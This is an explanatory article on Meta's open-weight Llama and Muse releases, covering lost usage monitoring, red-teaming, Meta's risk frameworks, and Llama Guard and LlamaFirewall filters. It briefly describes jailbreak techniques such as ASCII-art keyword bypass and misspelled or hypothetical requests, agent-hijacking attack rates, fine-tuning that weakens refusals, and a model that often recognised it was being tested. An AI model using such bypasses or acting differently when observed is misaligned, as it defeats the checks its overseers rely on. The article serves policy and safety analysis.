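# Meta's defense of releasing Llama's weights without seeing how they are used

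## What Meta cannot see after releasing Llama, and why it accepted this

Llama is a family of large language models, AI systems that answer questions and write text or computer code on request. Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, introduced the first one in February 2023. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. Llama is called an open-weight model because Meta has let the public download its weights since July 2023. Meta usually calls it "open source", but others dispute that label, partly because Llama's licence forbids some uses and Meta does not publish the training data.

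OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keeps the weights of its main models on its own servers and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which customers use to send requests over the internet. A company that runs a model this way can see who uses it, what they ask and what it answers. Meta gives up this visibility when people download Llama. In a March 2024 submission to the US government and a July 2024 essay by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta argued that releasing the weights is still acceptable and can even be safer than keeping them private.

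### One request, three routes

Suppose a fraudster asks a model for a note in which he pretends to be someone's son and begs for money to get out of trouble. If he uses the model through an API, the provider receives the request along with the account it came from. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain the prompt, the response and labels from automatic classifiers. The provider can refuse the request, withhold the answer or suspend the account. If the fraudster finds a wording that gets past the safeguards, the provider can change the model or its filters for everyone who uses the service. This visibility has gaps, since qualifying organisations can opt for a policy under which OpenAI retains none of their API data, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*.

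Now suppose the fraudster downloads Llama. Meta asks him to accept a licence, which includes an acceptable use policy listing forbidden uses, and may have no further involvement. The request never leaves the machine of the deployer, the person or organisation that runs the model in a product or for its own use. A business deployer can log requests, screen them with a safety classifier (a separate model that labels a request or an answer as safe or unsafe) and ban its own customers. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour. But the fraudster is his own deployer, so nobody else can do any of this with his copy. The only remaining obstacle is whatever tendency to refuse Meta trained into the model, and fine-tuning can weaken that too. Even if Meta releases a better Llama next year, it cannot make him delete the one he has.

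In the case between these two, a cloud company hosts Llama and rents out access. Microsoft's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct* page, for example, lists the model among those Microsoft sells directly through Azure, its cloud service. For models in this class, Microsoft filters prompts and answers in real time and runs algorithms that look for recurring signs of abuse. It may pass a sample of flagged traffic to an AI reviewer and, where necessary, to its own staff, and it can suspend a customer. Some customers get approval for lighter monitoring, with no stored prompts and no human review. None of the content goes to the company that made the model. Meta might receive commercial information, because Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* allows Microsoft, for one type of hosting, to share customers' contact details and volume of use with a model's publisher.

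| | API model | Llama hosted by a cloud company | Llama downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can log the request? | The provider | The cloud company, within its privacy terms | The deployer |
| Who can refuse it? | The provider | The cloud company or its customer | The deployer |
| Who can suspend the user? | The provider | The cloud company or its customer | The deployer, if the user is someone else |
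| Who can change the model in use? | The provider | The cloud company, or a customer with its own fine-tuned version | The deployer |

Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock, works similarly. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon may suspend customers who break its own terms or those of a model's maker, but it does not pass retained prompts to that maker. Under a recent change described in AWS's *Data retention*, customers who want Claude Fable 5 or its successors, closed models from the AI company Anthropic, must let Amazon keep their prompts and answers for up to 30 days and have people review them. Anthropic makes this a condition of access, although it never sees the traffic itself. If Meta demanded the same for Llama, a customer who objected could download the weights and run them elsewhere.

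### The three jobs of monitoring

A developer that monitors its model in use does three jobs. It finds and fixes flaws, such as wrong or dangerous answers. It blocks harmful outputs before they reach the user. It also detects abusers, such as someone whose requests together suggest fraud, and cuts off their access.

An API provider can use the same traffic to find and fix flaws, filter harmful outputs, and cut off abusers. Once Llama's weights are public, outsiders can still find flaws without seeing anyone's conversations, but no one can push the correction to copies already in circulation. A deployer can filter harmful outputs if it chooses to. Cutting off an abuser is harder, because Meta doesn't know who the abuser is and has nothing to withhold. Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* gives the most weight to banning, saying that closed companies can patch a model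 against a new trick but, "more importantly", can ban the people who misuse it.

### The leak, the senators and Llama 2

Meta granted access to the first Llama model, then spelled LLaMA, case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, under a noncommercial licence. In March 2023, Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that a user of the message board 4chan had posted the model as a torrent, a file that lets many people share a large download. Meta told Vice that it stood by its release strategy. It also asked the code-sharing site GitHub to take down a copy on copyright grounds, but a takedown doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

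On 6 June 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and senior Republican of a subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Zuckerberg that the leak had made LLaMA available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight". They argued that companies could update and control centralised models more effectively, "at least at this stage", whereas criminals would permanently have access to a model released to the public. As an example, they reported that LLaMA wrote the note from the supposed son, which ChatGPT declined to write. They accused Meta of releasing the model without meaningfully assessing the risk.

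They had little evidence of actual harm. They cited people who used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and a Stanford chatbot built on LLaMA that its makers withdrew because it gave false and troubling answers. They conceded that the full scope of abuse was not yet known, and that open access lets more people find and fix weaknesses. Their two most relevant questions were what Meta had done to track the "distribution, repurposing, and end use" of the model, and whether it had considered offering researchers an API instead.

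Six weeks later Meta instead widened access, releasing Llama 2 for research and commercial use to anyone who accepted the licence. In July 2024 it did the same with Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that it presented as a match for the best closed models. In its 2024 submission, Meta described the researchers-only release as the first step of a "progressive approach", in which it took in feedback before moving to a commercial licence, but that description omits the leak.

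### What Meta conceded to the NTIA

The submission was a reply to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. President Biden had ordered a report on powerful models with widely available weights, and in February 2024 the agency asked the public for comments. NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) had already said that the lack of monitoring of open models might worsen existing problems, such as fake intimate images and mass disinformation.

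Meta's 48-page reply follows the agency's numbered questions. Much of it concerns American leadership, competition and scientific research. Meta discusses lost visibility in a few short answers scattered through the reply, and makes plain concessions in three of them.

In question 2, the agency asked how the risks of open and closed weights compare. Meta answered that flaws in open models can be harder to fix, since the developer "can't issue patches (unlike for traditional software)". It also argued that bad actors who find a hole in a closed model are unlikely to report it, which leaves detection entirely to the API's owner. This is true, but bad actors who find a hole in Llama have no more reason to report it. The argument therefore depends on well-meaning outsiders, who can examine a model more closely when they have its weights. Meta concluded that responsible release reduces risk because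 so many of these outsiders will examine the model.

In answer 1.d, on forms of access, Meta accepted that APIs offer "multiple ways to check outputs and vet user behaviors", but again cited the wider scrutiny that open release allows. In answer 2.c, on privacy, it also accepted that a closed provider can classify prompts to catch attempts to extract personal information, though it added that such defences do not yet hold up against repeated attacks.

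The agency's most direct question, 5.d, was whether there is any way to regain control of weights once they are widely available, or to limit their use. Meta replied that it knew of no technical means that "determined, well-resourced, and capable actors" could not overcome. Read strictly, this leaves room for measures that would hinder ordinary users, but Meta did not propose any. When the agency asked in question 7.a what could reliably limit the end use of a model, Meta only referred back to 5.d.

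In the next sentence of 5.d, Meta gave this as the reason its approach concentrates on assessing and mitigating risks before release, and afterwards on assessment that draws on the wider open-source community. The reasoning is that a company that cannot recall a model must check it beforehand, then learn about the remaining problems from other people. Meta uses what it learns to improve later versions of Llama and Purple Llama, a set of safety tools that deployers can add to their own systems. Nothing in the answer would change a copy that someone has already downloaded, unless that person chooses to install the tools.

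Meta had two further arguments for accepting this. It wrote that closed models create an "illusion of security", because thieves can steal the weights or careless staff can leak them, and then only the developer knows enough about the model to limit the damage. It also asked the agency to judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing technology and closed models already make possible. It gave phishing as an example, since criminals wrote deceptive emails long before language models existed, and the harm comes only when someone opens one and acts on it.

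Secrecy is not complete protection, because restricted weights can leak, as the original LLaMA's did. But the risk of leaks does not make open and closed models equivalent. Unless its weights are stolen, an API provider can still suspend a user who commits fraud and repair the model, while a developer that publishes its weights gives up both abilities at release.

### Zuckerberg's essay of July 2024

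Zuckerberg published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* on the day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. The essay opens with Linux, the free operating system whose code anyone can read and modify. Large technology companies once built their own closed versions of Unix, an older system, and Linux overtook them because it was cheaper, more adaptable and in time more secure. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop the same way. The comparison is strong on cost and adoption but weaker on safety. Linux's maintainers can send out a patch, but Meta had told the NTIA four months before the essay that it could not do this for a model.

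The essay divides harm into two kinds. Unintentional harm is damage that the people running a system did not want, as when it gives bad health advice. Zuckerberg held that open models should be considerably safer in this respect, since many people can inspect them. Intentional harm is caused by someone who sets out to do it. To limit it, he relied on testing before release, on checking whether a model adds anything to what a search engine already finds, and on large institutions using their greater computing power to hold smaller bad actors in check. Neither argument involves Meta watching how people use Llama. That matters more for intentional harm, because a user who gets bad advice has every reason to complain, while someone using the model for fraud will not report it.

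Zuckerberg was open about Meta's commercial reasons. Selling access to models is not Meta's main business, so giving Llama away does not undercut its revenue as it would OpenAI's. He had also spent years building apps under Apple's rules for its phones, and did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed AI in the same way. If many companies built on Llama, they would improve the tools around it and lower the cost of running it, which would benefit Meta too. An API company collects usage logs in the course of selling its product, but to get them Meta would have had to keep Llama on its own servers and give up the wide adoption it wanted.

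In the essay, Zuckerberg also presents the missing logs as a selling point. He wrote that many organisations hold sensitive data they cannot send to a closed model over an API, that others do not trust the providers with their data, and that an open model lets them run everything themselves. Meta had made the same point to the NTIA in answer 1.d, a few lines above its concession about APIs. It said local hosting offers "a level of security not available through an API", because no data goes back to the model's developer, and gave the example of medical models that keep patients' records on site.

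Meta's inability to see how people use Llama is therefore both a benefit and a drawback in its case for release, since it keeps both a hospital's records and a fraudster's requests private. API companies face a smaller version of this tradeoff whenever they let a trusted customer switch off data retention, but they can choose which customers to trust. Zuckerberg later became more guarded about release, writing in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (reported in Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*).

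### Whether Meta offers a replacement for monitoring

The idea that outside scrutiny and testing before release "replace" monitoring is an interpretation, which neither document states. It rests mainly on two passages, one of which is answer 5.d, where Meta uses the phrase "for this reason" to move directly from the loss of control to the measures it relies on.

Before the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023, companies set out their safety policies under a list of headings, one of which was "Post-deployment monitoring for patterns of misuse". Under it, Meta (2023) wrote only "See response above", referring to its answer about vulnerabilities that people report after release. For Llama 2, that answer lists a public page for problems with the model, a form for risky outputs, a channel for security bugs and an email address for violations of the acceptable use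 policy. It adds that thousands of open-source contributors help to find risks more quickly. All of these depend on someone choosing to report a problem.

Meta's statements can be read more cautiously. The British reply also covered Meta's own chat assistants, which run on its servers, so the three words were not about Llama alone. And 5.d may only describe what a developer can still do after giving up control, without implying that this is as good as keeping it. But Meta also made stronger claims. It told the NTIA that responsible release reduces the risks of these models, and Zuckerberg wrote that open-source AI would be safer than the alternatives. Both statements can be true only if what Meta gains from openness outweighs what an API provider gains from seeing its users.

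## How flaws are found and fixed without central monitoring

Meta's case is strongest on the first of the three jobs, finding and fixing flaws. Meta tests a model, repairs what it can, and publishes the weights. It then uses reports from outsiders to change the next model or the tools around it. This process is better at finding flaws than at fixing them, so a lot depends on the tests before release.

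### Testing before release

Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it behave harmfully. Meta told the NTIA that over 350 people red-teamed Llama 2, including employees, contractors and specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. They asked about subjects such as human trafficking and criminal planning, and disguised requests as hypothetical questions, misspelled them or spread them over long conversations. Meta also tested whether the model could help someone produce weapons. Soon after the release, over 2,500 hackers at the DEF CON convention attacked Llama 2 and models from other companies.

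These figures measure effort rather than safety. Meta acknowledged that red-teaming is costly and that testers find only what they have the expertise to look for. API providers face the same limits, but by observing their users' attacks, they keep finding what the testers missed.

For Llama 3, Meta also ran uplift studies, experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without a model. These are directly relevant to marginal risk because the group without the model can still use the internet. Meta described two of them in its 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

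In the cyber study, 62 volunteers from Meta, half experienced in offensive security and half novices, attempted simulated attacks. Each first tried one challenge with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with the internet and the 405-billion-weight Llama. Neither group got significantly further through the stages of an attack with the model's help. But everyone used the model second, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison, and with only 31 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

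In the chemical and biological study, teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for an attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3, which could search the web, consult a library of scientific papers and run code. The participants had no formal training or a moderate amount, and specialists scored their plans on criteria such as scientific accuracy and chance of success. The teams with Llama did not score significantly better, and Meta concluded that releasing the model carried a low risk of aiding such attacks. The paper mentions a calculation to check that the sample was large enough, but not how many teams took part, which makes it hard to judge how large an effect the study could have missed.

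Both studies support Meta's decision to release that model in 2024. They are weak evidence about later models, which can carry out long tasks with little human help.

### What outsiders add

Meta told the NTIA that it had tracked dozens of improvements, feature requests and bugs from developers since Llama 2 came out. These led to changes in the next generation of models and in Purple Llama. The count mixes safety problems with ordinary software complaints, so it is evidence that people use the reporting channels, but it doesn't measure how much harm the reports prevented.

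A clearer example is BlenderBot 2, an earlier Meta chatbot. Outside researchers found ways to trick it into remembering false information, and Meta made BlenderBot 3 more resistant to the same attack. The process worked as Meta describes it, but the improvement did not protect anyone still running BlenderBot 2.

Outsiders can discover some flaws without open weights. Meta also cited ArtPrompt, a 2024 paper showing that forbidden requests could get past models' safeguards when key words were drawn out of keyboard characters. Meta said it was taking note of the findings for its future safety benchmarks. But the researchers bypassed closed models' safeguards in the same way, with only an ordinary customer's access. In answer 5.f of its submission, Meta accepted that people can test a model adversarially with a typical user's access.

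Access to the weights matters more for deeper research, such as checking whether a model has stored sensitive information or imitating a government-backed attacker who has a copy and can alter it. It also makes new safety methods easier to develop. For example, Meta's 2022 release of a model called OPT helped researchers at the University of Maryland develop watermarking, a way of marking text so that others can tell a machine wrote it. Developers of closed models can use such methods too.

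Meta replies to critics that developers of closed models miss flaws too, because abusers don't report the flaws they find and no outsider will have studied a closed model if it is stolen. The argument about theft is strong against a company that gives outside researchers no access, but weaker against one that lets them test its model through an API.

### Where the comparison with software fails

Meta supported its claim that openness improves security by crediting the open-source community with identifying and addressing the flaws Heartbleed, Shellshock, Spectre and Meltdown. These examples give the claim mixed support. Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in processors rather than in open-source code. Heartbleed had been in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014, and Shellshock had been in Bash, a common command-line program, for about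 25. Publishing code allows people to inspect it but doesn't ensure that anyone examines the part with the flaw.

Once someone found these flaws, though, the open-source approach worked well. A programmer could point to the faulty lines in OpenSSL, correct them and publish a new version, which anyone running a server could install.

A model's bad behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together, and rarely from a faulty line of code. To fix it, developers usually have to train the model further, then check that the training has not damaged something else. Meta wrote in answer 2.a that code fixes for open models can be applied universally, whereas changes to weights or training data often have to be tailored or require retraining. The software comparison therefore holds for the programs that run a model and the filters around it, but much less for the model itself.

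API providers find it just as hard as Meta does to repair a model's behaviour, but once they have, they can replace the model for every customer at once. When Meta publishes a better Llama, each deployer has to choose to switch, and one that has fine-tuned the old version may have to repeat that work.

People leave old software unpatched too, sometimes for years, but a flaw like Heartbleed endangers whoever runs the old version, which gives them a reason to update. A hospital has the same reason to replace a Llama model that gives its staff wrong answers. But if the flaw is that the model will help with fraud, a fraudster has a reason to keep the old copy. Outside scrutiny can therefore help honest deployers a lot, but it can do very little to stop a determined abuser who already has the weights.

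### What Meta's framework asks of an open release

Because Meta cannot correct a copy of a model once it is released, its rules for deciding what to release matter more than they would for a company that offers its models only through an API. Meta's first Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, defined three levels of catastrophic risk. Under it, Meta would not release a model at the "high" level and would stop developing one at the "critical" level.

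Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, replaced it. The new version covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, which means that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. It covers fraud only on a very large scale, so it excludes a single begging letter like the one in the senators' example.

The 2025 version relied mainly on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The 2026 version uses "substantially contribute", which means only that the model is a material factor, so more models should count as dangerous. But the restrictions on those models are looser. Meta may now deploy a high-risk model, or continue developing a critical one, if it has put safeguards in place and confirmed that they reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

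In April 2026 Meta wrote that its standards apply to models "whether they're open, controlled API access, or closed". The thresholds are the same, but Meta requires tougher testing when it plans to publish the weights:

- For a closed model, Meta assumes an attacker who can send requests and try to trick the model. For an open one, it also assumes an attacker who can retrain it.
- Before publishing weights, Meta gives the model extra training in the dangerous subject, to estimate the most that someone else could get out of it.
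- If Meta later opens a model that it first released as closed, it has to update its published risk report.

Meta's cyber tests start with simple hacking puzzles, and the model gets ten attempts at each. If it solves fewer than 75% of the puzzles in every category, Meta rates its cyber risk as moderate or lower. A model that does better must take harder tests, such as breaking into a defended network of several machines. Before releasing a model openly or offering it through an API that lets customers fine-tune it, Meta also runs the tests on versions it has fine-tuned to bring out their hacking ability.

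These requirements address the right threat, since anyone can fine-tune a downloaded model, but safeguards that survive fine-tuning are harder to find. If a hosted model has dangerous cyber skills, Meta can retest it with filters, request limits, identity checks, logging and abuse monitoring in place. Meta cannot impose any of these on a downloaded copy, so it has to rely mostly on safeguards trained into the model.

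In one of the framework's biological tests, Meta's example of an acceptable result for a model above the moderate level is a refusal or other safe answer to at least 80% of a set of dangerous requests, or at least 40% when testers use typical attacks. Up to 60% of the attacked requests could therefore get an unsafe answer. A company that hosts the model might notice someone making many such attempts and stop them, but nobody monitors a private copy. Meta says it may raise the thresholds for riskier deployments, but it gives no separate figure for open weights.

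Testing before release also assumes that the model behaves the same way afterwards. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, the outside tester Apollo Research found that Muse Spark, the closed model Meta released in April 2026, had the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had observed, meaning that the model often recognised it was being tested. That does not prove it behaved better because of the test. But Meta has a chance to see if a hosted model behaves worse in real use, while for a downloaded model it depends on others to notice and report the difference. Meta acknowledges in its own framework that it must observe models in use to judge whether safeguards are adequate.

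### From closed Muse Spark to Muse Spark Open

Meta released the first Muse Spark the day after it published the new framework. Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division formed in 2025, developed the model. Unlike with the Llama releases, Meta kept the model's weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg promised open models later in the Muse family.

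| 2026 | Model | How people could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Through Meta's own services |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Through Meta's services and an API |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | By downloading the weights |
| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Without a commitment from Meta to open the weights |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Through an API and a subscription coding product |
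| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | By downloading the weights |

Muse Glimmer is a fairly small model, with 30 billion weights. When Meta released it, the company also promised to open the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). That took just over nine weeks. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies Muse Spark Open as the promised model. By then Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3, and *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company would not say whether it would release that model's weights too.

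Muse Spark Open is much larger than any Llama model discussed so far, with 816 billion weights, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) shows it running on two Apple desktop computers. Someone with that equipment doesn't need a cloud company, so no host sees the requests.

Meta gave this model additional safety training because its weights would be public. It reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and said the model met its thresholds for release. By then it cited a framework with a new name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It directed readers to a model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report soon. People could therefore download the weights before Meta published the full report.

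Opening an older version has one advantage over how Meta released Llama 3.1. While a model is still closed, Meta can see how people try to misuse it and train the open version to resist those attempts. Meta does not give this as its reason for the delay, and the announcement of Muse Spark Open does not describe anything learned this way.

### Safety and commercial reasons for keeping models closed

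In July 2025, Zuckerberg spoke of being careful about what to open-source because of the safety risks of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave a broader explanation in October 2026. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reported him as saying that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons.

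In a 2024 submission to the NTIA, Meta said that not every model should be open, and gave the example of Audiobox, which generates speech and other sound. Meta let only a small group of researchers use Audiobox, partly because others might use it to impersonate people's voices. But the submission also said that releasing a model might not make business sense, given estimates that training one would soon cost more than $1 billion.

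In 2024, Zuckerberg argued that Meta could give Llama away because selling access to models was not its main business. The commercial reasons for withholding weights have since become stronger. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents the company's most capable models as products for API customers and subscribers, so publishing their weights would let other hosts sell the same service. *Life After Llama* interpreted the closed release of Muse Spark as a step towards competing with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. Even Muse Spark Open's licence limits some commercial use.

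Zuckerberg explained the return to open releases in August 2026 by writing that Meta would resume them "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running", according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. This explanation was not about safety either, and it suggests that at least part of the pause came from rebuilding the company's AI division.

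The EU's AI Act gives Meta a reason to open some models, but not its strongest ones. Kitson explains that the Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose what the law calls systemic risk.

Meta could have had both safety and commercial reasons for keeping Muse Wonder's weights private, so the decision alone doesn't show which mattered more, but test results could. If the model met Meta's thresholds when hosted but failed them after testers fine-tuned it, safety would be enough to explain the decision. If it met them in both cases, the explanation would have to be mainly commercial.

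## How Llama Guard and the Purple Llama tools filter harmful content

Once Meta publishes a model's weights, blocking harmful outputs is up to whoever deploys the model. In December 2023, Meta began offering deployers free tools for this under the name Purple Llama. *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) introduced two of them, CyberSecEval and Llama Guard, and recommended that deployers check all of a model's inputs and outputs.

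CyberSecEval is a set of tests that measure how often a model suggests insecure code and how readily it helps with cyberattacks when asked. Meta's first results showed meaningful risks of both kinds. A developer can use such results to choose a model or train it further, but the tests don't block anything once a product is running. Llama Guard, a safety classifier that runs beside the main model, blocks harmful content at that stage.

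The first release barely dealt with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page. In a blog post also titled *Announcing Purple Llama*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) complained that Meta's accompanying guide mentioned the problem only once and wrongly described it as an attempt to get around content restrictions.

### How Llama Guard labels a conversation

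In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) described how they turned the smallest Llama 2 language model, which has 7 billion weights, into a filter. They chose that size partly to keep the filter cheap for deployers to run.

To train Llama Guard, Meta took opening messages from Anthropic's harmlessness dataset. An internal Llama model wrote the answers, cooperating with some requests and refusing others. Meta's red team then labelled each message and each answer as safe or unsafe and assigned it a category. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs. Meta used three quarters of them for training and the rest for testing.

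The Llama Guard dataset covered six categories of harm: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Criminal planning had 3,915 unsafe prompts, while suicide and self-harm had only 89.

To check a message, the deployer's software sends Llama Guard a text with four parts:

- an instruction to judge either the user's message or the model's answer
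- the policy, which lists the forbidden categories and describes what falls under each
- the conversation
- the format for the verdict

Llama Guard outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories the message violates. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe because it falls under criminal planning.

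Llama Guard's verdict also comes with a score. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the score is the probability that Llama Guard's answer begins with "unsafe". The deployer picks a threshold and blocks any message that scores above it. A lower threshold stops more harmful messages, but also more harmless ones.

Because the policy is part of the text, a deployer can change it without retraining the filter. Inan and colleagues prepared Llama Guard for this by removing categories from the policy in some training examples. When they removed the category that a message violated, they relabeled the message "safe" so that the model would learn to follow the policy it was given. A pharmacy could therefore remove controlled substances from the policy and keep the other categories.

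### Meta's own test results

A filter's precision is the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, and its recall is the share of unsafe messages that it flags. Changing the threshold for flagging usually raises one and lowers the other, so Inan and colleagues plotted precision against recall at every threshold and reported the area under the curve. A perfect filter scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the share of unsafe messages in the test, which was roughly 0.5 for Meta's own data.

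They compared Llama Guard with OpenAI's moderation API and with Perspective API, a tool for detecting abusive comments:

| Test | Llama Guard | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's test set, prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's test set, answers | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation test set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

The results on Meta's test set favour Llama Guard, because the same team labelled the training and test examples using the same categories. The outside tests are a fairer comparison. On OpenAI's data, Llama Guard almost matched OpenAI's own tool, and it scored 0.872, beating that tool, when the policy included a few examples for each category. All three tools did much worse on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and chatbots.

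Anyone deploying Llama Guard has to choose a threshold for flagging prompts. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 86.4% of the unsafe prompts in Meta's test set, and 12% of the prompts it flagged were safe. It also flagged about 11% of the safe prompts, assuming the test set had the same mix of safe and unsafe prompts as the full dataset. GPT-4, which the team tried as a filter, caught 94.7% of the unsafe prompts, but 28% of the prompts it flagged were safe.

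Inan and colleagues warned that nearly all of the training data was in English and that prompt injection might get past the filter. Some harmful requests also look innocent. A request for a note from a son who needs money could come from a scammer or from the son himself. A filter that reads only the conversation can't tell which, however well it is trained.

### From Llama Guard 3 to the Muse models

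Later versions of Llama Guard handle more kinds of content. Llama Guard 3 came in several sizes, including one that reads images. Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, has 12 billion weights and checks both text and images (Hugging Face, 2025). Meta made it by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, one of its general-purpose models. According to the *Llama Guard 4 Model Card*, Meta trained it on the Llama Guard 3 data plus examples in more languages and with several images. It covers 14 categories of harm from a list by MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, according to Bansal's *Welcoming Llama Guard 4 on Hugging Face Hub*.

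On the same day Meta released LlamaFirewall, a set of protections for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An agent can do damage before it gives the user any answer to check. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) presents the system as a "final layer of defense" for this situation. It has three parts, as described in The Hacker News' *Meta Launches LlamaFirewall Framework* (2025):

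- PromptGuard 2 looks for prompt injections and for jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards.
- Agent Alignment Checks reads the agent's reasoning for signs that someone has diverted it from the user's goal.
- CodeShield scans the code that an agent writes and tries to stop it from producing anything insecure or dangerous.

Agent Alignment Checks fills a gap, since most such filters check only an agent system's inputs and outputs, as *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* points out. But Chennabasappa, one of LlamaFirewall's developers, told Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall* that the tool works with both open and closed systems, provided developers can add security measures to them, so it is not an advantage of open models in particular.

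With the Muse models, Meta still leaves filtering to deployers. *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's model card for a version that runs on ordinary computers, "strongly" recommends deploying the model with additional guardrails. It also describes tests in which filters screened the prompts and answers, but the released files it lists are the weights, an image encoder and a component that speeds up replies, with no filter. Protection matters for this model because Meta designed it for agents. In Siren AgentDojo, a test of how easily attackers can hijack an agent, 28.4% of the attacks on Muse Glimmer succeeded.

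Deployers can add Llama Guard 4 themselves, but it may not fit on a small machine. Muse Glimmer needs about 17 to 20 gigabytes of memory, and Meta built the model's smaller version for graphics cards with 24 gigabytes. That leaves little memory for Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion weights.

In its announcement of Muse Spark Open, Meta mentions the model's additional safety training but no new filter. It lists seven platforms that offer the model through an API, including Groq and Together AI, and each can screen its own customers' requests.

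### Independent tests of Llama Guard

By 2026 Llama Guard had fallen well behind other freely available filters. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, along with models' answers and the reasoning they wrote before answering. Some unsafe prompts used one or more of ten attack strategies, such as hiding a request in code. Three large AI models voted on whether each text was safe, and people reviewed the cases where none of the three could quote evidence for the verdict.

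The researchers scored the filters by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number and is low if either is low. A perfect filter scores 100.

| Filter | Weights | Prompts | Reasoning | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 7 billion | 39.9 | 24.3 | 34.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8 billion | 70.5 | 63.7 | 63.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 73.1 | 63.1 | 66.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |
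| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 85.5 | 71.8 | 81.5 |
| PolyGuard | 8 billion | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |

Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama Guard 3 on all three kinds of text. The smallest Qwen3Guard easily outperformed Llama Guard 4 with a twentieth as many weights, and it would also be easier to fit in memory alongside Muse Glimmer.

Llama Guard 4's F1 score of 62.9 is barely above the roughly 62 that a filter would get by flagging every answer, since 45% of the answers in the test were unsafe. F1 doesn't show how a filter's errors divide between missed harms and false alarms, but a score of 62.9 means that Llama Guard 4 missed at least 37% of the unsafe answers, or that at least 37% of the answers it flagged were safe.

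Part of the gap may come from the test. Wu and colleagues used their own categories of harm, so a filter trained on different categories will classify some cases differently. They also didn't test images, which Llama Guard 4 can check and many text filters can't. Still, a deployer who needs to filter text has little reason to choose Llama Guard 4 over these alternatives. This doesn't refute Meta's argument for open tools, since deployers can download the better filters too. But deployers still using the 2023 version of Llama Guard have the weakest filter in the table.

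### How much harm a shared filter can stop

Meta argues for sharing filters because many honest deployers could not build their own. Making even the first Llama Guard took thousands of examples labelled by specialists. The moderation services available at the time had fixed policies and worked only through APIs, so a hospital using one would have had to send its patients' messages to another company. With Llama Guard, the hospital can check messages on its own machines. It can also adapt the filter with relatively little data. When Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard further on a fifth of ToxicChat's training examples, it did about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 trained on all of them.

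In its submission to the NTIA, Meta wrote that tools such as Llama Guard, combined with its models, "increase safety at the system level". Zuckerberg predicted in his essay that Llama with such tools would likely be safer than closed models. The tools' overall effect depends on how many deployers use them and how accurate they are.

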